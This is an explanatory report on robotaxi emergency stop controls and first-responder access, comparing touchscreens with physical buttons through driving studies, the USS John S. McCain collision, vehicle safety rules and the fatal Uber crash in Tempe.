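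These steps differ in how much they depend on the car's computers. The support line needs a radio link and a car that responds to commands. A cage works partly because the ADS detects that the car has no way out, though a fire engine parked against the bumper would also physically block it. The door and seat belt have an effect only if a computer registers the change, and an empty car has no passenger's belt to unbuckle. The chocks work even if every computer has failed, but only once the car has stopped.

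To shut the vehicle down completely, crews cut a cable called the First Responder Loop, which carries low-voltage power to switches inside the main battery pack. Without that power, the switches open and isolate the battery from the motor. A factory emergency stop works in a similar way, but a cut loop cannot be reset by twisting a button. Tesla tells crews to make two cuts and remove the piece between them so that the ends cannot touch.

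The loops are the car's most independent shut-off, but crews may need Tesla's help or cutting tools to reach them. The main loop is under the bonnet, which has no outside handle that crews can use while the car has power. They have to ask Tesla's staff to open it remotely, and if that fails, Tesla sends a team. If the car has lost low-voltage power, crews can release the bonnet with an external 48-volt supply, but not with the 12-volt packs that work on most cars. The second loop is behind the right-hand seat, covered by interior trim on one side and two metal panels on the other.

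Cutting the loop alone leaves the low-voltage system running. To shut that down too, crews must cut the battery's negative cable twice and wait two minutes. This switches off the touchscreen and the outside speakers and microphones, so a crew that was speaking to Tesla through the car has to find another way to call.

The hazard lights give crews some information without a screen. In passages quoted by The Autopian, Tesla describes rapid flashing, at about twice the normal rate, as a sign that the car's autonomous mode is disabled. But a car with a connection fault also flashes rapidly while it tries to pull over. A police officer who sees this at a red light could reasonably conclude that the car will stay there, when it may be about to drive to the kerb.

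### The joystick and the firefighters' objections

Responders need Tesla's permission as well as the screen to move a Cybercab. SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab* quotes the procedure from Tesla's interaction plan. A uniformed responder shows a badge to a camera on the outside of the car, and a Tesla representative checks it and unlocks the "on-board vehicle controls". These seem to be the joystick that the two riders saw in September.

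The check is meant to stop a passenger or a thief from driving the car away, and the two riders who tried the joystick could not move the car. But it also means that someone standing beside the car cannot move it with the joystick unless the power, screen, camera, radio link and support centre are all working.

A touchscreen joystick is also harder to use than a physical one. It has no spring to return it to the centre and no edge that a thumb can feel, so the operator has to keep glancing at it while steering. The screen shows views from the car's cameras to help the operator, but in a video of one of the September incidents, some of those views were apparently not live, according to TechSpot. The joystick was locked at the time, so the images may refresh when staff unlock it. If they do not, a responder could steer by an old image that does not show a colleague standing beside the car.

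Matthew McElearney of the Austin Fire Department told NBC News that the Cybercab's touchscreen controls need power, limit the car's speed and take some training, or "maybe some finesse", to use. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his comments but gives no reply from Tesla. He added that crews may arrive wearing gloves or covered in dust and sweat, and that the car may be damaged. He did not want someone to roll the car slowly with their fingertips and find that "it zigs when it's supposed to zag". *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (Chemello, 2026) reports that Austin's crews had time with Tesla to learn about the car before it went into public service.

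These are predictions by an experienced user, McElearney, who did not describe a rescue in which the screen had failed. They fit how capacitive screens work and Tesla's own warnings about power, but they concern moving the car and provide little evidence about whether a passenger can stop it.

McElearney wants federal regulators to require a steering wheel. A wheel would be usable with gloves and allow fine control, but it might not work without power. Tesla has built some Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals for testing, but both controls are electronic. Without a low-voltage supply, the wheel would probably be as useless as the joystick.

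Pushing the car by hand also depends on power. Tesla allows it over very short distances, when there is little risk of fire and the car can be put in neutral. The parking brake engages if the car rolls faster than 8 km/h or its low-voltage power runs low. As Gizmodo notes, a Cybercab that has shut down completely may be hard to move. Tesla also advises against restoring low-voltage power after a collision because doing so could start a fire, so crews may have to wait for a tow truck that can lift all four wheels.

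An automated vehicle based on an ordinary model is simpler for crews to handle. MOIA America's *First Responder Interaction Plan* for Volkswagen's automated ID. Buzz van directs them to take the vehicle out of autonomous mode and move it manually. They should still contact the company, but they can use driving controls they already know.

Driving controls do not remove every delay. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin. ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* describes an officer getting into the car and telling the remote operator it had to move because of an active shooter. The ambulance turned around. Officials said the incident had no significant effect on patient care (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so the delay came from the car's automation and the process for taking control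 of the car. A physical control alone would not necessarily have prevented the delay.

### State rules on emergency access

The Austin cases fall under Texas law, which regulates operators more closely than vehicle controls. Texas authorises companies to run driverless vehicles but does not approve each model, and Austin's role is largely limited to coordination and emergency preparedness, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). A 2017 state law bars cities from regulating the vehicles. In Daily Dispatch's *First responders working to make autonomous vehicles safer in one Texas city*, McElearney calls the result "the wild west" and says the city's enforcement power is very limited.

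A 2025 Texas law added the authorisation requirement. It also requires companies to give the state a plan telling emergency responders how to reach the company's support staff, how to tell whether the vehicle is driving itself and how to remove it from the road. The company chooses how to do these things, so an on-screen joystick that needs a telephone call can satisfy such a rule as long as the plan describes it.

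Crews now have more information than when Tesla's service began. In May, a few weeks before the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had not yet trained Austin's emergency services. By the end of September 2026, those services had completed training on the Cybercab (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). Preparation varies between cities, and the Texas Tribune found in March 2026 that San Antonio's crews had training and quick-reference guidance while Dallas was still working out its procedures.

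Austin also tries to keep robotaxis away from emergencies. When officials expect many crews at a scene, they email the operators and ask them to avoid an area with a radius of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) for at least an hour (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*). This can prevent the need to move a car, but it doesn't help when one has already stopped inside the area. Crews in Austin have also complained that automated vehicles did not recognise hand signals. Tesla has designed the Cybercab to respond to clearly visible ones.

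A California law whose main duties began in July 2026 requires manufacturers to maintain a staffed telephone line for emergency officials and fit a two-way voice link that officials can use from beside the vehicle. Officials can also send a message directing a fleet to leave or avoid an area. Companies must publish instructions as well, and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) has chapters on deactivating autonomous mode and clearing the robotaxi from the roadway. An officer who cannot reach the screen can ask for help over the voice link, but still depends on someone answering.

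### Passengers who cannot use the screen

A blind passenger cannot find an on-screen button by touch, because the glass feels the same everywhere. The screen can read out its options, as phones do, but the passenger first has to know how to switch this on and then move through the options one at a time, which is slow in an emergency. Many blind people would do better with their own phones, which they have already set up to suit them, if the phone is in hand and has a signal.

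Some sighted passengers also have trouble using a touchscreen. Someone with a tremor may touch the wrong part of the screen, and a prosthetic hand may not register on a capacitive sensor. Smoke or bright sunlight can make the screen unreadable, and a person who has lost their glasses may be unable to read the labels.

Whether passengers can reach the control is a separate problem that depends on where the designer puts it. The Cybercab has a single screen in the centre of the dashboard. Most adults in its two seats can reach it, but a child held back by a seat belt or a passenger with limited arm movement may not be able to. Larger vehicles need several screens, and Zoox puts one beside each seat. A physical button can be just as badly placed. For example, an overhead button is of little use to someone who cannot raise an arm, even if it has Braille.

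A voice command would help many of these passengers because it could reach the ADS without anyone touching the screen. But it would need a microphone and speech software that work while people are shouting, and it would not help a passenger who cannot speak.

### What a screen does better

Unlike a simple button, a screen can confirm after a press that the car has received the request, show on a map where it is due to stop and explain why it is still moving. A passenger who can see that the car is heading for a lay-by 200 metres ahead has less reason to open a door in traffic. The joystick page in the TechSpot report included a prompt to close the cabin doors, an instruction that would otherwise need a label or a telephone call.

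A robotaxi's touchscreen can also display text in the language the passenger chose when booking, whereas factory stop buttons use no words. Deaf passengers can use written messages instead of calling support staff. The screen can also offer separate options for leaving the car at the next corner, stopping because someone is ill and reporting dangerous driving, which gives the ADS or the staff more information about the problem than a single button could.

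These advantages depend on accurate information. In Wuhan, one stranded passenger read on the screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. A display that shows "Pulling over" when it registers a touch, before the ADS has accepted the request, could mislead passengers in the same way. The message should come from the ADS itself. If no reply arrives within a second or two, the passenger needs a different message or another control to try.

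## Are people slower and less accurate with a touchscreen than with a button?

Even a touchscreen that works perfectly can slow people down, because they have to look at it. Drivers, who also have to watch the road, take about twice as long to touch a target on a screen as people who are just sitting in front of it. Robotaxi passengers don't have to watch the road, so the results for drivers apply to them only in part.

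### Finding a control by feel or by sight

A driver who knows a car can switch on the hazard lights without looking down. The driver reaches for the button from memory, then feels for its edge and corrects the last few centimetres by touch. The button moves under the finger, often with a click, so the driver knows the press worked. The driver can also rest a finger on the button while deciding whether to press it.

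*Drivers struggle to multitask when using dashboard touch screens, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) points out that drivers cannot find an on-screen control by feel. On most screens, feeling for a control would activate whatever the finger touched. Drivers have to look at the screen to find the button and then to check that the screen has responded. NHTSA recommends that drivers look away from the road for no more than 2 seconds at a time.

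Remembering where a control is helps only people who have used it before, and only if it is always in the same place. A first-time passenger can feel a button move but has no memory of where it is, so they get only part of the benefit that a driver gets from a familiar switch.

### Fitts's law

The time it takes to touch a target depends on its size and distance, whether it is a physical button or a picture of one. The psychologist Paul Fitts described the relationship in 1954, and researchers now often write it as

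MT = a + b log₂(A/W + 1)

where MT is the movement time, A is the distance to the target and W is its width. The constants a and b come from measurements of people doing the task. The logarithm is called the index of difficulty and is measured in bits. Since the formula uses only the ratio of A to W, doubling a button's width helps as much as halving its distance.

Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Touchscreens in Motion*, used this law to measure how well people operate a touchscreen while driving. They combined speed and accuracy into one figure, throughput, in bits per second. To calculate it, they replaced each target's drawn width with an "effective width", about 4.13 times the standard deviation of the points where fingers landed. People who hurried and missed therefore did not score better than people who took more care.

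Throughput was 5.78 bits per second for people only using the screen and 2.42 for people also driving. Dividing a button's difficulty by these figures gives a rough movement time. The table lists these times for a small and a large button, both 40 cm from the hand.

| Button width | Index of difficulty | Time when not driving | Time when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | log₂(400/10 + 1) = 5.4 bits | 0.9 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
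| 80 mm | log₂(400/80 + 1) = 2.6 bits | 0.4 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The large button saves about half a second for someone who is not driving and more than a second for a driver. These are only estimates, because the widest target in the experiment was 10.3 mm. They also cover only the hand movement. Someone in an emergency first has to remember that a stop button exists and work out where it is, which could easily take longer.

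### Vibration, braking and stress

A passenger reaching for a touchscreen has their arm extended and unsupported. An adult's arm weighs roughly 3.5 kg, so if the car brakes at 4 m/s², the arm tends to swing forward with a force of about 14 newtons, equal to the weight of a 1.4 kg object. If the screen is on the dashboard, this mostly pushes the finger towards the glass. A swerve is worse for accuracy because it moves the finger sideways, perhaps onto a different icon. With a handle or a raised button, the passenger can hold on to the control before operating it.

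Rough roads shake the hand and the screen by different amounts, so touches scatter more widely around the point a person is aiming at. If the scatter is the same in every direction, the chance of missing a round button is

exp(−r²/2σ²)

where r is the button's radius and σ is the standard deviation of the touches in each direction. Suppose that σ is 2.5 mm in a smooth ride. A button 10 mm across then has a miss rate of about 14%. If a rough road doubles the scatter to 5 mm, the miss rate rises to about 61%. With a button 40 mm across, it would be about 3 in 10,000 on the same rough road. The scatter figures are invented, but they show why a small button that works well in a parked car may be very difficult to hit in a moving one.

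Gloves make a finger broader and dull its sense of touch, so the wearer can't feel fine details such as Braille. Gloves matter less with a large button that moves a long way, because the wearer can feel the movement through the hand and wrist.

Under stress, people's hands tremble, they have less attention for an unfamiliar display, and they tend to fall back on practised movements. In Marketplace's *For US Navy destroyers, old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019), the naval reporter Megan Eckstein said that "in an emergency, everything is muscle memory". Sailors who moved to another ship could find the same touchscreen controls in different places, so their practised movements no longer worked.

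### Experiments with drivers

Shen and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, tested 16 licensed drivers with an average age of about 26. The participants drove a fixed route through a simulated city while touching targets on a 12.4-inch tablet to the right of the steering wheel. The targets lay in a ring, so the hand had to move in many directions. In the hardest condition, participants also listened to a series of numbers and kept repeating the one they had heard two numbers earlier. This memory task imitated the mental effort of dealing with traffic and other distractions. For comparison, eight people did only the touchscreen task.

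| Measure | Touchscreen only | While driving | While driving, with the hardest memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement time per touch | 0.56 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.37 seconds |
| Missed targets | 5.6% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Throughput | 5.78 bits per second | 2.42 bits per second | 2.01 bits per second |

Driving doubled the movement time, partly because drivers often returned their hand to the wheel between touches and so had to reach farther. Throughput, which takes the actual distance into account, still fell by 58%. The rise in missed targets was not statistically significant, because some participants were far more accurate than others. The memory task slowed people by another 20% but barely changed how often they missed, so they seem to have given up speed to stay accurate.

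Using the screen also made people drive worse. Their average distance from the centre line rose from 0.355 to 0.406 metres, or about 14%. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 41.9%, which does not match these averages.

Participants often began reaching for the screen before they looked towards it. This happened in about 72% of cases during the hardest memory task. They appear to have started these reaches from a rough memory of where the screen was and looked down only to finish them.

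The experiment is good evidence that driving and using a touchscreen interfere with each other. It does not show how much better a physical button would be, because the researchers did not test one. The equipment they describe has no motion platform, so bumps and braking did not jolt participants' arms as they used the touchscreen.

A Swedish car magazine did compare touchscreens with buttons, though less rigorously. For Vi Bilägare's *Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds* (2022), drivers took eleven modern cars and a 2005 Volvo V70 without a touchscreen to an airfield. At 110 km/h, they carried out four tasks:

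- switching on the heated seat and the defroster and raising the temperature by two degrees
- turning on the radio and finding a particular station
- resetting the trip computer
- dimming the instrument lights and switching off the central display

The drivers had time to get to know each car beforehand.

| Car | Time for all four tasks |
|---|---|
| Volvo V70 (2005), no touchscreen | 10.0 seconds |
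| Dacia Sandero | 13.5 seconds |
| Volvo C40 | 13.7 seconds |
| Tesla Model 3 | 23.5 seconds |
| BMW iX | 30.4 seconds |
| MG Marvel R | 44.9 seconds |

The eleven modern cars took about 25 seconds on average, two and a half times as long as the old Volvo V70. But the slowest modern car took more than three times as long as the fastest, and the two fastest were within 4 seconds of the V70. Vi Bilägare says those two did well because their screens were simple and not overloaded with features. The BMW had more physical buttons than the Tesla but was slower, which the magazine attributes to the BMW's complicated menus.

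Some problems came from the position and visibility of the controls rather than from menus. In the Volkswagen ID.3 and the Seat Leon, the temperature controls were unlit touch-sensitive areas below the screen, so drivers could not see them at night. They were always in the same place, like a button, but lacked a button's feel. In one car, the driver had to look down by 56 degrees to see the bottom of the screen, compared with 20 degrees in a Mercedes GLB.

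The test is better evidence that design affects how long a task takes than that every touchscreen takes two and a half times as long as buttons. The magazine does not report the number of drivers or repetitions, and the only car without a touchscreen was 17 years old and had fewer functions to search through. Manufacturers may also have changed their software since 2022.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

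Early on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* that the crew thought they had lost steering, although the steering equipment was working throughout.

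About a year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional controls with a system built around touchscreens. The helmsman still steered with a physical wheel, but the throttles for the two propeller shafts were sliders on a screen. Software determined which control station could steer the ship or change its speed.

Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the captain came to distrust the system after repeated false alarms. He often ran it in a backup mode with less automation. In normal mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering. The Singapore government's report, *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, 2018), explains that in backup mode any station could take control without permission. This let sailors elsewhere on the ship take over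 if the bridge was destroyed, but it also made an accidental transfer easier.

Shortly before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor at the neighbouring station, called the lee helm, to take over the throttles.

| Time | What happened | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:20 | Steering moved to the lee helm while the crew were transferring the throttles | The helmsman still had the steering |
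| 5:20:39 | The helmsman turned the wheel without effect and reported a loss of steering | The steering had failed |
| About 5:22 | The captain ordered a lower speed, but only the left propeller slowed | The two throttles were linked |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at the back of the ship took over the steering | They now had control |
| Seconds later | A sailor on the bridge pressed an override button, which took control back | The button sent control to the back of the ship |
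| 5:23:27 | The sailors at the back regained the steering | They had control, correctly |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collided | |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder a few degrees to the right, and it went to the centre when steering moved to the lee helm, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. This turned the ship slightly. A mismatch between the throttles then made the turn much sharper. One sailor had transferred the left throttle through an on-screen menu but was interrupted before transferring the right one, which someone else then transferred. The throttles became separated during the transfer, so moving one slider no longer moved the other. The right propeller kept driving the ship at 20 knots for 68 seconds after the left one slowed.

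The crew regained lasting control of the steering 2 minutes and 48 seconds after the helmsman's report, 31 seconds before the impact. They could have regained it almost immediately with the emergency override button on the helmsman's console, which returned steering to the station where it was pressed. In its findings, reproduced by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the NTSB concluded that pressing the button as soon as the steering seemed lost would probably have avoided the collision.

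Sailors knew this control as the "big red button". Many thought it transferred steering to the back of the ship, the opposite of what it did. Although it was a dedicated emergency control, it failed because the crew misunderstood its function. The steering wheel was also physical, but turning it did nothing once the software had transferred control to another station.

The touchscreen is most clearly to blame for the mismatched throttles. With two levers side by side, a sailor can see and feel whether they are moving together. The NTSB, quoted in Naval Technology's *US Navy to replace touchscreens with mechanical controls*, made this point and added that mechanical throttles also convey direction and force. On the McCain, sailors had to rely on a small checkbox. The lee helmsman remembered checking it, but the ship's data showed that the shafts were still separate.

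The accidental transfer of steering had more to do with software and layout. Each station showed who was steering, but only in a small box with green text slightly larger than ordinary word-processor type. A large warning light, or a larger message on the same screen, might have prevented the confusion. Investigators never established which action caused the transfer, and the sailors involved denied touching anything that could have caused it.

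Poor training made these problems worse. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the system had received at most an hour of instruction, and the helmsman had steered the ship by himself only six times. The Navy's manual did not mention the checkbox that linked the throttles, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. The crew were also short of sleep.

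The NTSB named the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the backup mode as a contributing factor and found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. Riviera's headline, *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, therefore claims more than the investigators found.

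The Navy decided to bring back physical throttles after surveying its crews. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis called the touchscreen controls "overly complex" and said that throttles were probably the crews' most common request (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). The Navy planned to start installing them in the summer of 2020, and ProPublica reported that it intended to refit 32 destroyers over about seven years. Task & Purpose reported that the new throttles would complement the touchscreens, not replace them. The Navy also wanted screens to show information in the same place on every ship of a class.

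The survey recorded sailors' preferences but did not measure their speed. Their preferences still deserve some weight because they had used the controls at sea and because the NTSB's findings about the throttles were similar.

### Rules for cars with human drivers

Car safety organisations have also begun to favour physical controls. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars sold in Europe out of five stars, has assessed the main driving controls since January 2026 under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). To get full marks, a car needs physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, horn, windscreen wipers and emergency call, according to New Mobility News' *Euro NCAP to punish manufacturers for excessive touchscreen controls* (2024).

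All About Industries' *Comeback of the buttons* adds the gear selector to that list and describes looser rules for less urgent functions. Drivers may switch on assistance systems or lock the doors with a touch-sensitive surface if they can identify it by feel. Functions such as rear-window heating may be in a touchscreen menu if they take no more than two steps.

Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but manufacturers face financial pressure from buyers who compare ratings. New Mobility News reported in March 2024 that physical controls would account for only 5 of the 100 points for safe driving. A car can still earn five stars without them, according to Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026*. ANCAP, the rating programme for Australia and New Zealand, is also asking for buttons, including for headlights and wipers (Haghani, 2026, *Yes, those big touchscreens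 in cars are dangerous*).

In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was seeking comments on a draft standard that would legally require physical controls for 19 functions, according to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026). The standard would apply to all newly manufactured vehicles from July 2027.

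| | Euro NCAP | China's draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Points towards a safety rating | Compulsory once adopted |
| Start | January 2026 | Planned for July 2027 |
| Indicators, hazard lights, horn, wipers and gear selector | Physical for full marks | Physical |
| Emergency call | Physical for full marks | Physical |
| Switching on driver assistance | Touch-sensitive surface allowed if drivers can identify it by feel | Physical |

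The Chinese draft also covers window controls and a shutdown button for electric cars, and sets a minimum size of one centimetre, according to heise online's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions*. The ministry's reasons include making controls accessible, more reliable and usable without looking, Internet Info Agency reported in February.

These rules are mainly for drivers, and the published summaries do not mention a control that lets a robotaxi passenger stop the vehicle. The closest equivalent is the emergency call, which passengers may also need, and both Euro NCAP and the Chinese ministry want a physical button for it. If regulators think a call for help should not depend on a touchscreen, it would be odd to let a stop control depend on one.

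### Passengers who can look at the screen

The main objection to applying this evidence to robotaxis is that passengers do not have to steer. The objection is largely correct about speed. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, people who were not driving needed only 0.56 seconds per touch, even with targets about a centimetre wide. If passengers are already looking at a stop button on the screen, a physical button can save them only a fraction of that time. The findings on lane-keeping do not apply to passengers.

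The objection is weaker if the passenger is looking somewhere else. Someone who sees the car heading for a pedestrian will be watching the pedestrian. To press an on-screen button, they have to look away just when they need to know whether the car is braking. A passenger struggling with an attacker or bent over in pain may not be able to look at the screen for long either. These passengers are in a similar position to a driver, though a touchscreen may not delay their response by the same amount.

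A real emergency would probably affect touchscreen use in the same direction as the memory task did, because a passenger trying to work out what the car is doing has less attention left for the screen. Real fear could have a larger effect, since repeating numbers in a simulator is not much like being afraid.

Muscle memory helps passengers much less than it helps drivers, who use the same indicator stalk thousands of times. A passenger may never have pressed a stop button in a robotaxi. On a first ride, a large labelled touchscreen icon directly ahead could be quicker to find than a physical button overhead. Even regular passengers may have trouble learning one movement, because Tesla, Waymo and Zoox put their controls in different places.

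Vi Bilägare's finding about complicated menus also applies to passengers, because searching a menu takes time even for someone who can keep looking at the screen. The Pull over option in Waymo's cabin preferences has this disadvantage. Both a physical button and an on-screen button that is always visible avoid it.

People can still misunderstand an emergency button when it is physical. In the McCain collision, trained sailors misunderstood one on their own ship, so passengers can hardly be expected to guess what one does in an unfamiliar taxi. Zoox's Emergency Call Button could cause the same confusion.

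The results for drivers apply most directly to safety operators, who have to watch the road throughout the trip. Safety operators also have the training and practice to benefit from muscle memory, which is a strong reason to give them a physical control.

Neither Shen and colleagues nor Vi Bilägare asked anyone to stop a vehicle in an emergency, so their experiments cannot show how much time a passenger would lose by using an on-screen stop instead of a button. A direct test would put untrained people in a moving vehicle, present an unexpected danger and compare the two controls with the same position, label and size.

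### Larger buttons and vibration feedback

Designers can remove much of the touchscreen's disadvantage by making the on-screen stop button large. By the estimates above, widening it from 10 to 80 mm halves the movement time, whether or not the person is driving. Accuracy on a rough road could improve even more. Designers have to weigh these gains against the greater risk of someone touching a large button by accident, such as with an elbow.

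The on-screen button should also stay in one place. Shen and colleagues' participants often started to reach before they looked, which works only if the target is roughly where they expect it. A corner of the screen works well because passengers can steady their fingers on the frame and use it as a landmark. Two of the touchscreen cars in Vi Bilägare's test came close to the car with buttons, which suggests that a simple layout can help considerably.

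Vibration can give a flat screen some of the feel of a physical button. When the screen registers a touch, a small motor or similar device shakes the glass, so the passenger can feel that the touch worked without looking for a message. In the simplest version, the screen vibrates only after the finger has landed, so the vibration does not help the passenger find the button.

A more elaborate screen also measures how hard the finger presses, so a passenger can slide a finger lightly over the glass, feel a pulse at the edge of the stop button and press harder to activate it. This comes closer to using a physical button, though the passenger still has to know roughly where to start. A rough road or thick gloves could mask a weak pulse, and the pulse confirms only that the screen has registered the touch, not that the vehicle will stop. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Vi Bilägare tested vibration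 feedback, so their results can't be used to estimate how much time it would save.

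## Will a person press the button in time?

A person has to notice a danger, understand that the vehicle is not dealing with it, decide to intervene and reach the control before the stop signal can travel to the brakes. The choice between a physical button and a touchscreen mainly affects the reach. At city speeds, the vehicle usually travels farther during the earlier steps.

### From danger to standstill

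Between the moment a danger becomes visible and the moment a vehicle stops, it travels

D = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), each second of delay adds about 14 metres. Braking takes another 24 metres or so at the EU's normal limit of 4 m/s², or about 12 metres in a hard stop at 8 m/s².

The next table compares invented but plausible times for a safety operator with a finger already on a button and a passenger who has to remember that a stop control exists and reach for it. Both are watching the road.

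| Step | Safety operator | Passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Understand that the vehicle is not responding | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Decide to stop it | 0.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Reach and press the control | 0.1 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Signal reaches the brakes | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Brakes take hold | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Total before braking | 1.5 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
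| Distance to standstill at 8 m/s² | 33 metres | 73 metres |
| Distance to standstill at 4 m/s² | 45 metres | 85 metres |

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and the automated driving system does not detect them. The operator can stop the vehicle in time if the button triggers hard braking, but with gentle braking the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. If a passenger has to press the button instead, they are still deciding whether to intervene when the vehicle reaches the pedestrian at full speed, after about 2.9 seconds, so neither a better button nor stronger brakes would help.

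A press that comes too late to prevent a collision can still reduce the harm. If the pedestrian were 70 metres away, hard braking after the passenger's press would cut the impact speed to about 26 km/h, leaving the vehicle with about a quarter of its original kinetic energy.

Some of these delays depend on the control and some on the person.

| Cause of delay or longer braking | Extra distance at 50 km/h |
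|---|---|
| A small on-screen button instead of a large one (about half a second) | 7 metres |
| Braking at 4 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 12 metres |
| Looking at a phone for 3 seconds | 42 metres |
| A ten-second call to remote support before anyone stops the vehicle | 139 metres |

Whether the control is a physical button or a touchscreen matters least of the factors compared here, unless the person can't find it at all. A vehicle travels much farther before stopping if the design requires a conversation first than it does with any touchscreen.

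Driving more slowly helps, but it shortens the braking distance proportionally more than the distance travelled during the passenger's delay. At 20 km/h, hard braking takes only about 2 metres, but the vehicle still travels 24 metres in the 4.4 seconds before the passenger acts.

A passenger's stop control therefore suits dangers that last several seconds or develop slowly. It could help when a vehicle drives into a closed road, as Elliot Slade's Waymo did, or keeps running red lights. It could also help with illness or a fire in the cabin. It will rarely prevent a collision with someone who steps into the road, or correct a sudden swerve. In those cases, the vehicle needs automatic braking that works even when the ADS has made a mistake.

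### Watching a system that rarely fails

The times in the table apply only if both people are paying attention. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long people could stay attentive. They watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported its occasional double jumps. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

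People also check an automated system less carefully because it usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, summarises the research. Investigators have found complacency in air traffic control, in aviation and in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so a supervisor may pay less attention to a more reliable system.

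In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment that measured the effect. Participants did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. They caught about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did much better, which is a reason not to give a safety operator other work.

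Drivers who are watching the road can also fail to act in time. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 people drove on a test track in a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers hit it, although they had been told that the system had limits, and many had their hands on the wheel and were looking at the obstacle. They had noticed the danger but expected the car to deal with it.

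A robotaxi passenger is at least as likely to make this mistake, because the company has told them that they don't have to drive. Most research on how quickly drivers take back control measures the time from when the car sounds an alert. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 such studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. But an ADS that has failed to detect a pedestrian cannot warn the passenger, who has to recognise the failure unaided.

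These experiments mostly concern drivers or trained operators. They support the conclusion that people notice rare failures late, but they do not show how often a passenger would press a stop button.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and a safety operator was in the driver's seat.

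The Uber operator had every physical control she needed. According to the NTSB, she could disengage the automated driving system by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console. Uber instructed operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. She could have ended the automated driving and braked in one movement by pressing the pedal.

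Instead, she was streaming a video on her phone, which lay at the bottom of the console. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance, earlier in the trip on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds.

| Time | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before impact | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the ADS classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
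| 3.9 seconds | Comes out of a bend, with the pedestrian 74 metres ahead | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | ADS recognises an emergency but holds back its braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding back its braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | ADS disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
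| 0.7 seconds after impact | | Brakes |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and prevent the collision. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped the car in time. The margin may have been slightly longer, because at the braking force police measured, the car needed about 22 of the available 74 metres to stop, which left about 2.6 seconds before it had to brake. By either estimate, a person watching the road could have prevented the death with the controls already in the car.

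Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. In the fatal collision, the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

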